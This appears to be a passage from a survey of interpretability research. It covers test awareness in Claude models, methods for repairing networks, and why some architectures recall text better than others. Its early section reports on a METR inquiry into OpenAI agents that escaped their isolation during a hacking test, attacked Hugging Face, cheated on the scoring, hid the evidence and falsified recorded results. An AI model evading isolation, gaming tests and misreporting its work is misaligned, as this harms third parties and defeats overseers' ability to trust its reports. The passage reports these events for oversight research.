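Test awareness has remained a problem in later Claude models. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, reports that the model's outputs mentioned being tested more often than Mythos Preview's did, though one set of tests found the opposite. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 also represented its reckless actions as transgressive while taking them. Anthropic also introduced more detailed measurements of test awareness at that time. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

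In the August report, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic explains in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, that it had become less certain after a series of incidents during cybersecurity tests. It therefore changed its assessment because of behaviour that people had observed from the outside. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, kept the estimate at "low".

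Anthropic announced two models on 9 November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, and that the company relies on interpretability alongside monitoring, transcript reviews and outside testing.

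Anthropic chooses which concepts to look for in its own models and which episodes to publish. Much of the checking also depends on Claude. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that when evaluators come largely from the same family as the model, their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions. The same concern applies to the Mythos Preview analyses, where Claude sorted the flagged transcripts and the verbalizer was a version of the model itself. Outside researchers can't settle this because, without the weights, they can't train a second autoencoder or repeat the steering, as they can with the public AuditBench models.

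### An outside inquiry that relied on text

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI.

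The investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' full written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also spoke to nine researchers. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring worked so they could cheat. It didn't need latents for this, because the agents had written openly about cheating and how to hide the evidence.

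Transcripts also have weaknesses as evidence. In about 7% of them, agents had falsified some of the recorded results of their commands, though METR found only small trials of this. The investigators had too much text to read themselves, so they left much of it to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI provided the data and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the report mentions every important omission. To check the data for gaps, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the actions that had produced them.

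The investigators couldn't run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. They could read the agents' written reasons for their behaviour, but couldn't change the prompt or an activation to test whether those reasons had caused it. The inquiry didn't cover how the behaviour had arisen in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation should ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, which could take weeks or months. The Mythos Preview results suggest starting with a text search of the training data, now that investigators know which behaviour to look for.

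## Repairing the network, and whether simpler methods do as well

Which repair is suitable depends on the likely cause that an investigation has found. Each repair can also do its own kind of damage.

| Repair | Cause it suits | Side effects to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Change the data and retrain | Examples that taught the fault | Loss of abilities that the same examples taught |
| Fine-tune on good examples | A tendency that earlier training strengthened | The fault surviving in contexts the tests miss |
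| Remove a component or latent | Information that the task doesn't need | Worse results on other tasks that use it |
| Edit weights | A wrong or outdated fact | Changes to related facts, or no change when the wording differs |
| Steer at run time | A tendency that is too strong or too weak | Less relevant or less fluent answers |

Changing the data is the most direct repair when particular examples caused the fault. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites a robot-learning study that used influence scores to find the demonstrations that were making the robot worse. The study reached state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original training data. But retraining a large model is expensive, so developers often fine-tune it instead. A few correct examples can be enough to repair the model, as with the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code.

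Fine-tuning can also be limited to the part of the network that a diagnosis has identified. Zhang and colleagues describe this as updating a chosen set of weights $w$ while freezing the rest:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w-\eta\,\nabla_w\mathcal{L}(D)$$

Here $D$ is a set of examples of the wanted behaviour, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on them and $\eta$ is the step size. The weights $w$ might be those of a few neurons when correcting one fact, or those of a whole attention head or layer when changing a broad ability.

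An engineer can also ablate a component at run time, or weaken it by multiplying its output by a number such as 0.5. The weights stay the same, so the engineer can undo the change immediately, but the cause of the fault remains in the model. If the cause is the network's design, the engineer may have to change that design.

Orgad and colleagues recommend using standard benchmarks to check that a repair doesn't change unrelated behaviour. They also recommend comparing each repair with prompting or ordinary fine-tuning, because interpretability researchers often compare their methods only with other interpretability methods.

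### Removing gender from a classifier of professions

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) repaired a classifier that relied on a spurious cue. They had trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell professors from nurses based on short biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted profession perfectly.

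Marks and colleagues tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. It got the profession right 61.9% of the time, but its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time, so it had mostly learned to detect gender.

Their repair, called SHIFT, starts by finding the latents that affect the classifier's answers. If $C(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the training label $y$ for biography $x$, the effect of switching off latent $i$ is

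$$\text{effect}_i = m(x\mid f_i=0)-m(x), \qquad m(x)=-\log C(y\mid x)$$

A positive effect means the latent was helping the classifier. Marks and colleagues estimated these effects with integrated gradients and found a circuit of 67 latents. The effects alone can't show which latents to remove, because on this training data a latent for women helps the classifier as much as a latent for nursing.

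A person therefore has to decide which latents are irrelevant to the profession. Marks and colleagues read the texts that most strongly activated each latent and looked at which tokens became more or less likely when they ablated it. They judged 55 of the 67 latents irrelevant, including some that promoted words associated with women in women's biographies. They set these to zero, then retrained the linear classifier on the same biased biographies, leaving the language model unchanged.

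| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 latents removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 latents removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Guessing would give a gender accuracy of 50%, so the repair removed nearly all of the classifier's reliance on gender. The repaired classifier matched the overall accuracy of one trained on balanced data, but was 2.9 percentage points less accurate for the group with the lowest accuracy. Retraining on the biased biographies could have taught the classifier to use gender again, but it didn't, probably because little information about gender remained in the activations.

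The human judgements also worked better than an automatic choice that had more information. Marks and colleagues used the balanced set to find the 55 latents that contributed most to gender accuracy. Removing those latents gave the same overall accuracy but only 62.9% in the worst group. Removing 55 neurons chosen the same way gave 75.5% overall. They had also planned to judge neurons by hand, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

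This is strong evidence that a diagnosis can guide a repair, but the test favoured SHIFT. Marks and colleagues had built the dataset, so they knew that gender was the cue when they judged the latents. Someone who didn't know might keep a latent for a less obvious cue, just as people using heat maps failed to notice a blurred background. The comparison also leaves out the simpler repair of deleting names and pronouns from the biographies before training. If balanced data can be collected, training on it is probably better. SHIFT is most useful when this is impossible, for example because the examples of each class come from different sources.

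### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Removing gender required knowing which latents encoded it. Correcting a wrong fact means replacing information, and the obvious place to do this is the layer that stores it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, already knew.

They located each fact using causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For the prompt "Paris is located in", they added noise to the activations for "Paris", which made the model less likely to answer "France". They then restored the original activations in five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. The more this raised the probability of "France", the more information about the fact those layers seemed to carry.

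Next, they used an editing method called ROME, which changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They tried it at nine different layers. If the false answer's probability was $p$ before the edit and $p^*$ after it, the edit's success was

$$\text{rewrite score}=\frac{p^*-p}{1-p}$$

For example, an edit that raised the probability from 0.2 to 0.9 would score $0.7/0.8=0.875$.

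If the assumption were right, edits would work better in layers where tracing had found the fact. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13). At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, which measure edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

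ROME's high success rate may exaggerate this result. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they measured whether the new answer also appeared for reworded prompts, and whether the edit changed answers for similar subjects (an edit about Paris, for example, shouldn't change answers about Marseille).

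The result also held for another model, another dataset and a localization method that replaces activations with zeros. The noise in causal tracing, which can make a network behave abnormally, is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing and strengthening facts, using four editing methods. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance. It helped most when the goal was to make the model give the right answer despite the noise, a task that closely matches causal tracing but has little practical use.

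Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers have added to the residual stream. Tracing shows where the model carries a fact when it answers normally, whereas editing requires knowing where a change would most effectively alter the answer. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the fact was stored where the edit was made, although researchers often use edits to confirm claims about where facts are stored.

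Tracing has still been useful for editing, because it showed that the last token of the subject is important, and ROME works better there than at other tokens. But to choose a layer, an engineer would do better to try the edit at several layers on a sample of facts and compare the success rates and side effects. The experiments covered only short factual prompts in fairly small models, so location may matter more when the fault is a harmful behavior.

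### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

A repair inside the network may be unnecessary if an instruction works as well. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on the two- and nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. Each method had to make the model include a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers to ordinary instructions. They tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in each model, taking the concepts from the automatic labels of sparse autoencoder latents.

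Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept ($c$), followed the instruction ($r$) and read as fluent text ($f$). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

$$S=\frac{3}{1/c+1/r+1/f}$$

An answer rated 2, 1 and 2 would score 1.5. If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0, so a method can't do well by making the model talk about the bridge and ignore the instruction.

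Wu and colleagues also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept in a passage. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a random passage with the concept above a random passage without it, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
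| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder, latents chosen from examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

LoRA fine-tunes a small set of added weights. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both detection and steering. Prompting was the best way to steer. On the larger model, it scored about 1.07, compared with at most 0.19 for the sparse autoencoder. Stronger steering always made the model follow instructions less well.

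For detection, a linear probe was far better than an autoencoder latent chosen by its label. Much of this difference came from the choice of latent. The probe had learned from 144 labelled examples per concept, and when Wu and colleagues used the same examples to choose the latents, the autoencoder's score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The test was also fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914. If someone already knows what to look for and has labelled examples, a probe is still the better choice because it takes much less compute to train. An autoencoder is more useful for suggesting concepts that nobody has thought to label.

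Good detectors weren't necessarily good for steering. The linear probe was among the best at detection but among the worst at steering, and choosing better latents for detection didn't improve steering at all. Hase and colleagues similarly found that knowing where a model represents something was a poor guide to changing its behaviour.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underestimated sparse autoencoders because the latents had poor labels. They relabeled the latents using the tags people had given to posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. For example, they labeled a latent "baseball" if it was active on posts with that tag and rarely on others. They kept the latents that best matched a tag and chose a steering strength for each. For several of the site's forums, these latents steered the larger Gemma model about as well as LoRA had in AxBench,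 though prompting was still better.

This is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that autoencoders have caught up with fine-tuning. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from the original study, which used different concepts. Prompting also did better with the new labels, possibly because they were simpler, so LoRA might have improved too. Jørgensen and Hansen also selected the latents with the clearest matches, whereas an engineer needs a latent for a particular fault and may not find a good one. They describe steering as "controlled" damage to the model, and think it is more useful for testing what a latent means than for running a product.

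AxBench measures how well a method adds a concept to an answer, while someone repairing a model usually wants to remove a behaviour. Prompting can also remove behaviours, as it did in the Gemini shutdown experiment. But it is less reliable when users try to get around the instructions, and it can't remove information such as gender from a classifier that doesn't take instructions. In those cases, fine-tuning or ablation is a more relevant comparison than prompting.

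### What interpretability research should be judged by

These comparisons bear on a wider dispute about how to measure progress in interpretability. Orgad and colleagues propose judging research by the decisions it makes possible. They call a finding actionable if it leads someone to do something they wouldn't otherwise have done, for a purpose outside interpretability. They also consider how precisely the action is specified and how well it has been tested. SHIFT does well by this standard because its steps are explicit and Marks and colleagues measured the result, though only on a small model.

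Much other work does less well. Orgad and colleagues report that 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on this subject drew criticism from at least one reviewer for not being actionable enough. They also concede that many lines of research lack decisive evidence that interpretability beats the alternatives. They think it has the most to offer where making models larger doesn't solve the problem, as with hallucination, and where retraining the whole model would be expensive. Their strongest claim is that no one can fully establish what a model is trying to achieve without looking inside it. That may be true, but it doesn't show that current methods can do so.

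Nanda and colleagues, who set out Google DeepMind's pragmatic approach in December 2025, also want evidence from useful tasks. They recommend working on specific problems and using proxy tasks, which are measurable substitutes for the real goal, to learn quickly whether a method helps. They consider partial understanding good enough if it solves the problem. The approach depends on choosing good proxies. For example, AxBench would be a poor proxy for finding a hidden fault because it gives every method the name of the concept in advance.

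Researchers agree less about which goals should count. Orgad and colleagues say that some consider safety the only one, citing both Nanda and colleagues and Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025). Others worry that using interpretability to improve performance is "dual use", since the same knowledge could make dangerous systems more capable. Orgad and colleagues would count improvements in both performance and safety.

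Some researchers think it is too early to judge the field by its uses. David Bau argues for research driven by curiosity, because nobody can yet predict which techniques will prove useful. Leo Gao defends the more ambitious goal of finding circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. He expects this understanding to remain useful as models change, which a quick solution to one problem might not. This is a reasonable argument against rejecting a method after one bad benchmark result. But the editing experiments show that better understanding doesn't automatically lead to better control, so even researchers with this more ambitious goal have to test whether their findings improve control.

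Another proposal is that the field should aim for debuggability. Researchers would have to trace a failure to a mechanism, change that mechanism with predictable results, and certify that the change preserves the wanted behaviour on a defined set of inputs. The explanation needn't be the only possible one, so it wouldn't matter that many circuits can reproduce the tiny XOR network, as long as the chosen circuit also predicts the effects of interventions.

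Certification is the hardest part because it has to cover every input in the set, including those nobody has tested. Marks and colleagues, for instance, showed that their repair worked well on a sample of biographies, but didn't prove that it would work on every biography of a nurse or professor. Such a proof would require formal verification, which is difficult for transformers because of how attention works. It would also require precise definitions of the inputs and the behaviour to preserve, which are possible to write for XOR or strings of parentheses but much harder for harmful advice.

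## Why some architectures recall text better than others

An engineer can compare a faulty network with a working copy part by part, but networks with different architectures don't have matching parts, so it is harder to find out why one performs better. Researchers have made good progress in explaining why some language models are better at recalling something from earlier in the same text. They started with a gap in average scores, found the words responsible for it, and traced much of the difference to a few attention heads.

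A transformer recalls earlier text through attention. For every token it has read, an attention head stores a key vector $k_j$, which later tokens can search for, and a value vector $v_j$, which they can copy. At token $i$, the head compares a query vector $q_i$ with all the stored keys and averages the values, giving the most weight to the closest matches. Leaving out a scaling factor, its output is

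$$y_i=\frac{\sum_{j\le i} e^{q_i\cdot k_j}\,v_j}{\sum_{j\le i} e^{q_i\cdot k_j}}$$

This store grows with the text, so generating long texts takes a lot of memory and time. State-space models (SSMs), such as Mamba, instead compress the preceding text into a fixed-size memory, which they update at every token. They can generate text much faster, but they have to discard information before it is clear whether it will be needed.

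Associative recall is a simple test of this ability. After `A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C`, the next token should be 3, because 3 followed C earlier. Researchers call the first C the key, the 3 its value and the last C the query, by analogy with the vectors in attention. A model needs the same skill in ordinary text to predict "Rice" when an article mentions "Tim Rice" and later repeats "Tim".

### The words behind the gap

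By 2023, several architectures without attention seemed to predict text about as well as transformers. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Zoology* by training 17 models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the Pile, a large collection of text. Most of the alternatives were gated convolutions, such as Hyena, H3 and RWKV. A convolution mixes each token with earlier ones, using weights that depend only on the distance between them. Gating then multiplies the result by a transformed copy of the input.

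The researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. They also measured perplexity on only the tokens that probably require recall. They counted a token if it completed a pair of adjacent tokens that had already appeared in the text. They excluded pairs that occurred more than 1,250 times in the training data, because a model could have memorised common pairs like "Barack Obama". Only 6.4% of tokens qualified.

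| Model | Parameters | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 125 million | 11.01 | 2.16 | 12.45 |
| Hyena | 158 million | 11.60 | 5.00 | 12.28 |
| RWKV | 169 million | 11.64 | 5.70 | 12.29 |
| H3 | 168 million | 12.06 | 6.75 | 12.60 |

Hyena and RWKV were slightly better than attention on the other tokens, but much worse on recall. If $P$ is a model's perplexity on all tokens and $P_R$ its perplexity on recall tokens, the share of the gap due to recall is

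$$\text{share}=\frac{0.064\,\log\!\big(P_R^{\text{conv}}/P_R^{\text{attn}}\big)}{\log\!\big(P^{\text{conv}}/P^{\text{attn}}\big)}$$

For Hyena, recall tokens contribute $0.064\log(5.00/2.16)=0.054$ to the gap in log perplexity with attention, and the total gap is $\log(11.60/11.01)=0.052$, so recall accounts for all of it. Across the gated convolutions, recall accounted for 82% of the gap on average. Making the network bigger didn't solve the problem. A Hyena model with 1.4 billion parameters had a perplexity of 3.43 on recall tokens, while an attention model with 70 million parameters, trained on a fifth as much text, had 2.41.

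This is error analysis, which identifies wrong predictions without looking inside the networks. The rule for choosing tokens is also rough, because context can make a repeated word likely without any recall, and the rule misses ideas repeated in different words.

The result was surprising because gated convolutions had already scored perfectly on tests of associative recall. But those tests required only one recall per text and used fewer than 50 different tokens. Real text often requires several recalls over different distances, with a much larger vocabulary. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore built a harder test with several queries per text and 8,192 possible tokens. Attention solved it with vectors of 64 numbers at every text length they tried, up to 512 tokens. The gated convolutions reached 90% accuracy only when their vectors had at least as many numbers as the text had tokens.

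Eyuboglu, Arora and Zhang, in *Zoology (Blogpost 1)*, explain why this might happen. In `A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C`, the answer is five tokens before the query, but it would be seven tokens before if the query were A. An attention head can match the query to its key at any distance. A convolution applies the same shift to every text, so a model needs a different convolution for each possible distance. In the convolutional solution they worked out by hand, each vector has to be wide enough to hold a copy of the entire text, though a trained network might solve the task differently.

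They also tested the diagnosis by adding attention to three layers of a simplified gated convolution with 354 million parameters, applying it only at tokens that had already appeared in the text. Perplexity on recall tokens fell from 5.98 to 2.35, close to the transformer's 1.98. With the same amount of attention at random tokens, perplexity was 6.17. This is better evidence than the error analysis because it shows that adding what the network supposedly lacked closes most of the gap with the transformer.

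The random control at this size is not ideal, because it also made the model worse at everything else. In a smaller model, attention at random tokens lowered perplexity on recall tokens from 8.68 to 5.33, and attention at repeated tokens lowered it to 2.70. So attention improves recall even when placed at random, but it helps much more at repeated tokens.

### From the diagnosis to Based

Attention at repeated tokens still requires the model to store the whole text. In *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024) tested how well models could recall text with less memory. They proved that to solve their recall test in general, any recurrent model needs a memory that grows at least in proportion to the length of the text, so a model with a fixed memory must fail on some texts once they are long enough. In their experiments,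 giving an architecture more memory almost always improved its recall, but recall also differed between architectures with the same amount of memory. Among existing designs, Mamba had the best recall with a small memory, while H3 and Hyena did much worse.

Their own architecture, Based, relies mainly on linear attention. This replaces the exponential in ordinary attention with a product $\phi(q)\cdot\phi(k)$, which lets the model add each new token to a running total of fixed size:

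$$S_i=S_{i-1}+\phi(k_i)^{\top}v_i,\qquad \phi(q)\cdot\phi(k)=1+q\cdot k+\tfrac12(q\cdot k)^2$$

The expression on the right is the start of the series for $e^{q\cdot k}$, so it is accurate only when $q\cdot k$ is small. If a matching key scores 3 and the other keys score 0, ordinary attention gives the match about 20 times the weight of each other key, but linear attention gives it only 8.5 times the weight. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues suspected that linear attention lacks the precision to compare and shift neighbouring tokens, so they added short convolutions, which mix only a few neighbouring tokens, and ordinary attention over the most recent 64 tokens.

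They trained models of about 1.3 billion parameters on the same ten billion tokens:

| Measure | Transformer | Based | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, all tokens | 7.26 | 7.43 | 7.48 |
| Perplexity, recall tokens | 1.74 | 1.87 | 1.96 |
| Extracting facts from FDA documents | 73.2% | 24.4% | 12.9% |
| Short common-sense questions | 47.6% | 46.7% | 46.8% |
| Tokens generated per millisecond | 0.99 | 24.28 | 25.69 |

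Based, Mamba and the transformer were nearly equal on overall perplexity and common-sense questions. On the FDA documents, Based did almost twice as well as Mamba but only a third as well as the transformer. The diagnosis had led to a better architecture of its kind, but the trade-off between memory and recall remained.

It is less clear which part of Based gives it local precision. Hazy Research's *Based* (2024), a post by the Stanford group behind the architecture, reports that short convolutions can replace the attention windows, changing perplexity by less than 0.1. In the paper's comparison of smaller models, removing the windows raised perplexity by 0.26, from 8.65 to 8.91, while removing the short convolutions instead raised it to 8.74. In a version whose linear attention had about twice as much memory, removing both raised it from 8.58 to 9.49. The model seems to need some way of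 mixing neighbouring tokens, but either windows or short convolutions alone provide much of the benefit.

The designers improved on their earlier models without examining the activations of a trained network. They knew which words those models predicted badly, had a theory of why, and based the new design on that theory.

### Following the key through small networks

*Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025; a different Arora) examined the inside of trained networks to find out how each architecture gets from the query to the value. The researchers trained small networks on associative recall, with 32 key-value pairs and one query per text. Most comparisons used two-layer networks.

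They used activation patching. They first corrupted the key, for example by changing the first C in `A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C` to another letter, so the query had nothing to match. Then they restored the original activation at one token, between the first and second layers, and checked whether the network answered correctly again.

If restoring the activation at the 3 brings the answer back, the first layer must have copied information about C to that position. The second layer can then find C stored with the 3 and copy the 3 to the end. This is induction, which transformers carry out with the induction heads described earlier. If restoring the activation at the last C works instead, the first layer has already retrieved the answer. Arora, Rathi and colleagues call this direct retrieval. Direct retrieval can also happen in the second layer, in which case restoring the activation at the first C brings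 the answer back.

The table gives the average probability of the right answer for networks with vectors of 256 numbers. These averages differ slightly from the share of questions a network gets right.

| Architecture | Original text | Key corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 8.3% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
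| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| Hyena | 29.9% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 29.9% |
| H3 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

Restoring the value made Attention and Based recover completely, so they use induction. Mamba and Hyena recovered only at the query, which suggests they retrieve directly in the first layer. H3 hadn't learned the task, since guessing among the 32 values in the text would give about 3% accuracy.

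The researchers could test this explanation without patching. Induction takes two layers in these architectures, so networks that depend on it should fail with only one. Attention and Based did fail with one layer, while Mamba's accuracy rose from 91.25% to 96.25%.

### Mamba's short convolution

Mamba and Based both contain short convolutions. In the version of Based that Arora, Rathi and colleagues trained, a short-convolution layer comes before a linear-attention layer. The convolution can move the key to the neighbouring value's position, and linear attention can then look up the value. When they replaced the short convolution with a long one, Based could no longer do the task.

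Mamba has a short convolution inside every layer, which mixes each token with the three before it. Mamba still learned the task when this convolution covered only the current token and the one before. It failed almost completely when the convolution covered only the current token or was removed. But a short convolution isn't sufficient, because Hyena has one too and did badly.

The researchers then patched the output of the convolution inside Mamba's layers. In nine of the ten Mamba networks that had learned the task to a useful extent, the first layer's convolution moved information about the key to the next key. In the example, F receives information about both C and 3, and the rest of the layer can retrieve the 3 from there. The tenth network moved information about the key to its value, as attention does.

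Mamba therefore uses one layer, rather than a transformer's two, to join the key and value at one position and later look them up. Arora, Rathi and colleagues conclude that Mamba performs induction too, if induction means any mechanism with these two steps. The earlier patches had missed the joining step because they tested activations only between layers. Someone using patching to compare architectures should therefore check inside a layer before deciding that a step is absent.

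The arrangement can also vary within one architecture. F is two tokens after C, so a convolution that reaches back only one token can't join the pair at F. Mamba still learned the task with such a convolution, probably by joining the pair at the 3 instead.

In real sentences, the key and value often aren't neighbours. After "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by", a model has to link John with chicken across another word. Arora, Rathi and colleagues imitated this with strings from an artificial grammar, in which related symbols can be different distances apart. They found that the mechanism depends on the task as well as the architecture. Most architectures used the same mechanism as before, but Mamba could now learn the task even without its short convolutions, giving the right answer a probability of 93.4%. Restoring the value brought back most of this version's performance,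 so it had learned the two-layer form of induction.

### Gather and aggregate heads in pretrained models

Small networks trained only on recall may not work like full language models. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) studied models with seven or eight billion parameters that were trained on ordinary text. They began with MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. A model has to answer with a letter, so besides knowing that the right answer is, say, "Access Point", it must find that "Access Point" is option B, which is a form of recall.

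Removing layers one at a time from the end of Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer, steadily lowered its scores on knowledge benchmarks where the model rates whole answers rather than choosing letters. Its MMLU score stayed high until one particular layer was removed, then collapsed. The smallest version that still did well had about four billion parameters. With only one head left in each of its last two layers, it still scored 66.3% on MMLU.

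| Heads kept in the last two layers | MMLU | Knowledge benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Gather head and aggregate head | 66.3% | 39.1% |
| Aggregate head only | 24.4% | 39.2% |
| Gather head only | 25.6% | 39.2% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 39.2% |

The gather head collects information about each option at the line break that ends it. The aggregate head then attends to these line breaks from the end of the prompt and gives the most weight to the one for the right answer. Removing either head from the pruned model reduces its accuracy to about the 25% expected from guessing.

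The stable knowledge scores are weaker evidence than they appear. The six knowledge benchmarks offer two or four choices per question, so guessing would average about 33%. The pruned model already scored close to this, at 39%, so its score could not fall much further. It may also have scored low partly because it lost the layers that turn knowledge into an answer, rather than the knowledge itself.

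The full Llama model gives better evidence that the effect is specific. Bick and colleagues disabled 20 heads that mattered in a separate recall test, which required looking up words in a made-up dictionary. Its MMLU score fell from 68.1% to 38.1%, while its knowledge score fell only from 68.5% to 64.8%. But the full model depends much less on any one head. With 20 dictionary entries, its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 76% without the gather head and to 62% without the aggregate head. Other heads must be able to do some of the same work, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2.

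### Gathering and aggregating without attention

Bick and colleagues also studied two SSMs, Falcon-Mamba-7B and Llamba-8B. SSMs don't calculate attention weights, but researchers can rewrite their updates as a table of how much each token draws on every earlier one, and use it to look for gather and aggregate heads. Bick and colleagues pruned the models and restricted the suspected heads so that they could only gather within an option or aggregate from the ends of options. They report that the models did as well on MMLU as before.

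The SSM heads had smoother, less precise patterns, so the gather heads picked up material from outside an option and the aggregate heads also drew on tokens near the line breaks. The SSMs also needed more heads. In the pruned models, one aggregate head recovered 98% of Llama's MMLU score, two recovered 95% of Llamba's, and four recovered 86% of Falcon-Mamba's.

When Bick and colleagues disabled 30 of the recall heads in the full Llamba-8B, its MMLU score fell only from 60.7% to 58.1%. They think recall is spread across many weak heads. Another possibility is that Llamba mainly uses different heads for MMLU than the ones they chose with the dictionary test.

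To test whether aggregation was the weak point, they built another SSM by training each layer separately to imitate the corresponding layer of Llama. It scored 64% on the knowledge benchmarks, against Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, against Llama's 67%. They then put Llama's layers back one at a time. Most replacements made little difference or lowered the score, but restoring the layer with the strongest aggregate heads raised MMLU to 50%. Replacing just one head in that layer raised it to 44%, and replacing two was enough to reach 50%.

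This is strong evidence about that particular model, since one attention head accounted for about a third of the gap, but weaker evidence about what SSMs can learn. The replacement head fitted unusually well because it came from the same model that the SSM layers imitated, and the separate layers hadn't been trained to work together. Llamba-8B, which has a similar design but was properly trained, scores 60.7% on MMLU without any attention. Training can evidently close much of the gap on this benchmark, although Llamba is still far behind Llama at extracting facts from web pages (20.0% against 90.8%).

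### Whether the architectures share a mechanism

Arora, Rathi and colleagues found that transformers use induction and most SSMs use direct retrieval, whereas Bick and colleagues say that both kinds of model gather and aggregate. Bick and colleagues attribute this apparent disagreement to the different models and tasks. They studied large models trained on natural language, while Arora, Rathi and colleagues trained networks of up to three layers on artificial data.

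This is plausible, and the grammar experiment supports it somewhat, because Mamba used a different mechanism when the task became more like language. But the models in the two studies differ in depth, size and training data, so comparing them can't establish which of these differences matters.

The disagreement is also smaller than it first appears. When Arora, Rathi and colleagues patched inside Mamba's layers, they found a joining step followed by a lookup, which resembles gathering and aggregating. In `C 3 F`, Mamba combines the pair at F, just after the pair ends, much as a gather head combines the information in an option at its final line break. Both groups' results are consistent with different architectures using different parts to carry out the same two-step strategy. On this reading, SSMs recall text less well because they carry out the same two steps less precisely and with less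 memory.

The evidence for that reading is still indirect because the groups used different tests. Bick and colleagues mainly removed and restricted heads, while Arora, Rathi and colleagues restored activations at chosen tokens. A more direct comparison would be to corrupt one word in the made-up dictionary, then restore activations inside Falcon-Mamba at that word, at its number and at the entry that follows.

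### Hybrid models

If precise recall needs only a few attention heads, a model could do everything else with layers that need less compute. Hybrid models do this by combining a few attention layers with many SSM or convolution layers. Zamba2-7B, for example, has about six Mamba layers for every attention layer.

Bick and colleagues tested whether Zamba2 depends on attention for aggregation. They stopped nine attention heads from bringing information to the last token, but left the heads' other work and all the Mamba layers unchanged. MMLU fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while knowledge scores stayed at about 70%. The Mamba layers couldn't do the aggregation instead, even though SSMs trained without attention learn to aggregate to some extent. Aggregation seems to have become concentrated in the attention heads during training because they do it best.

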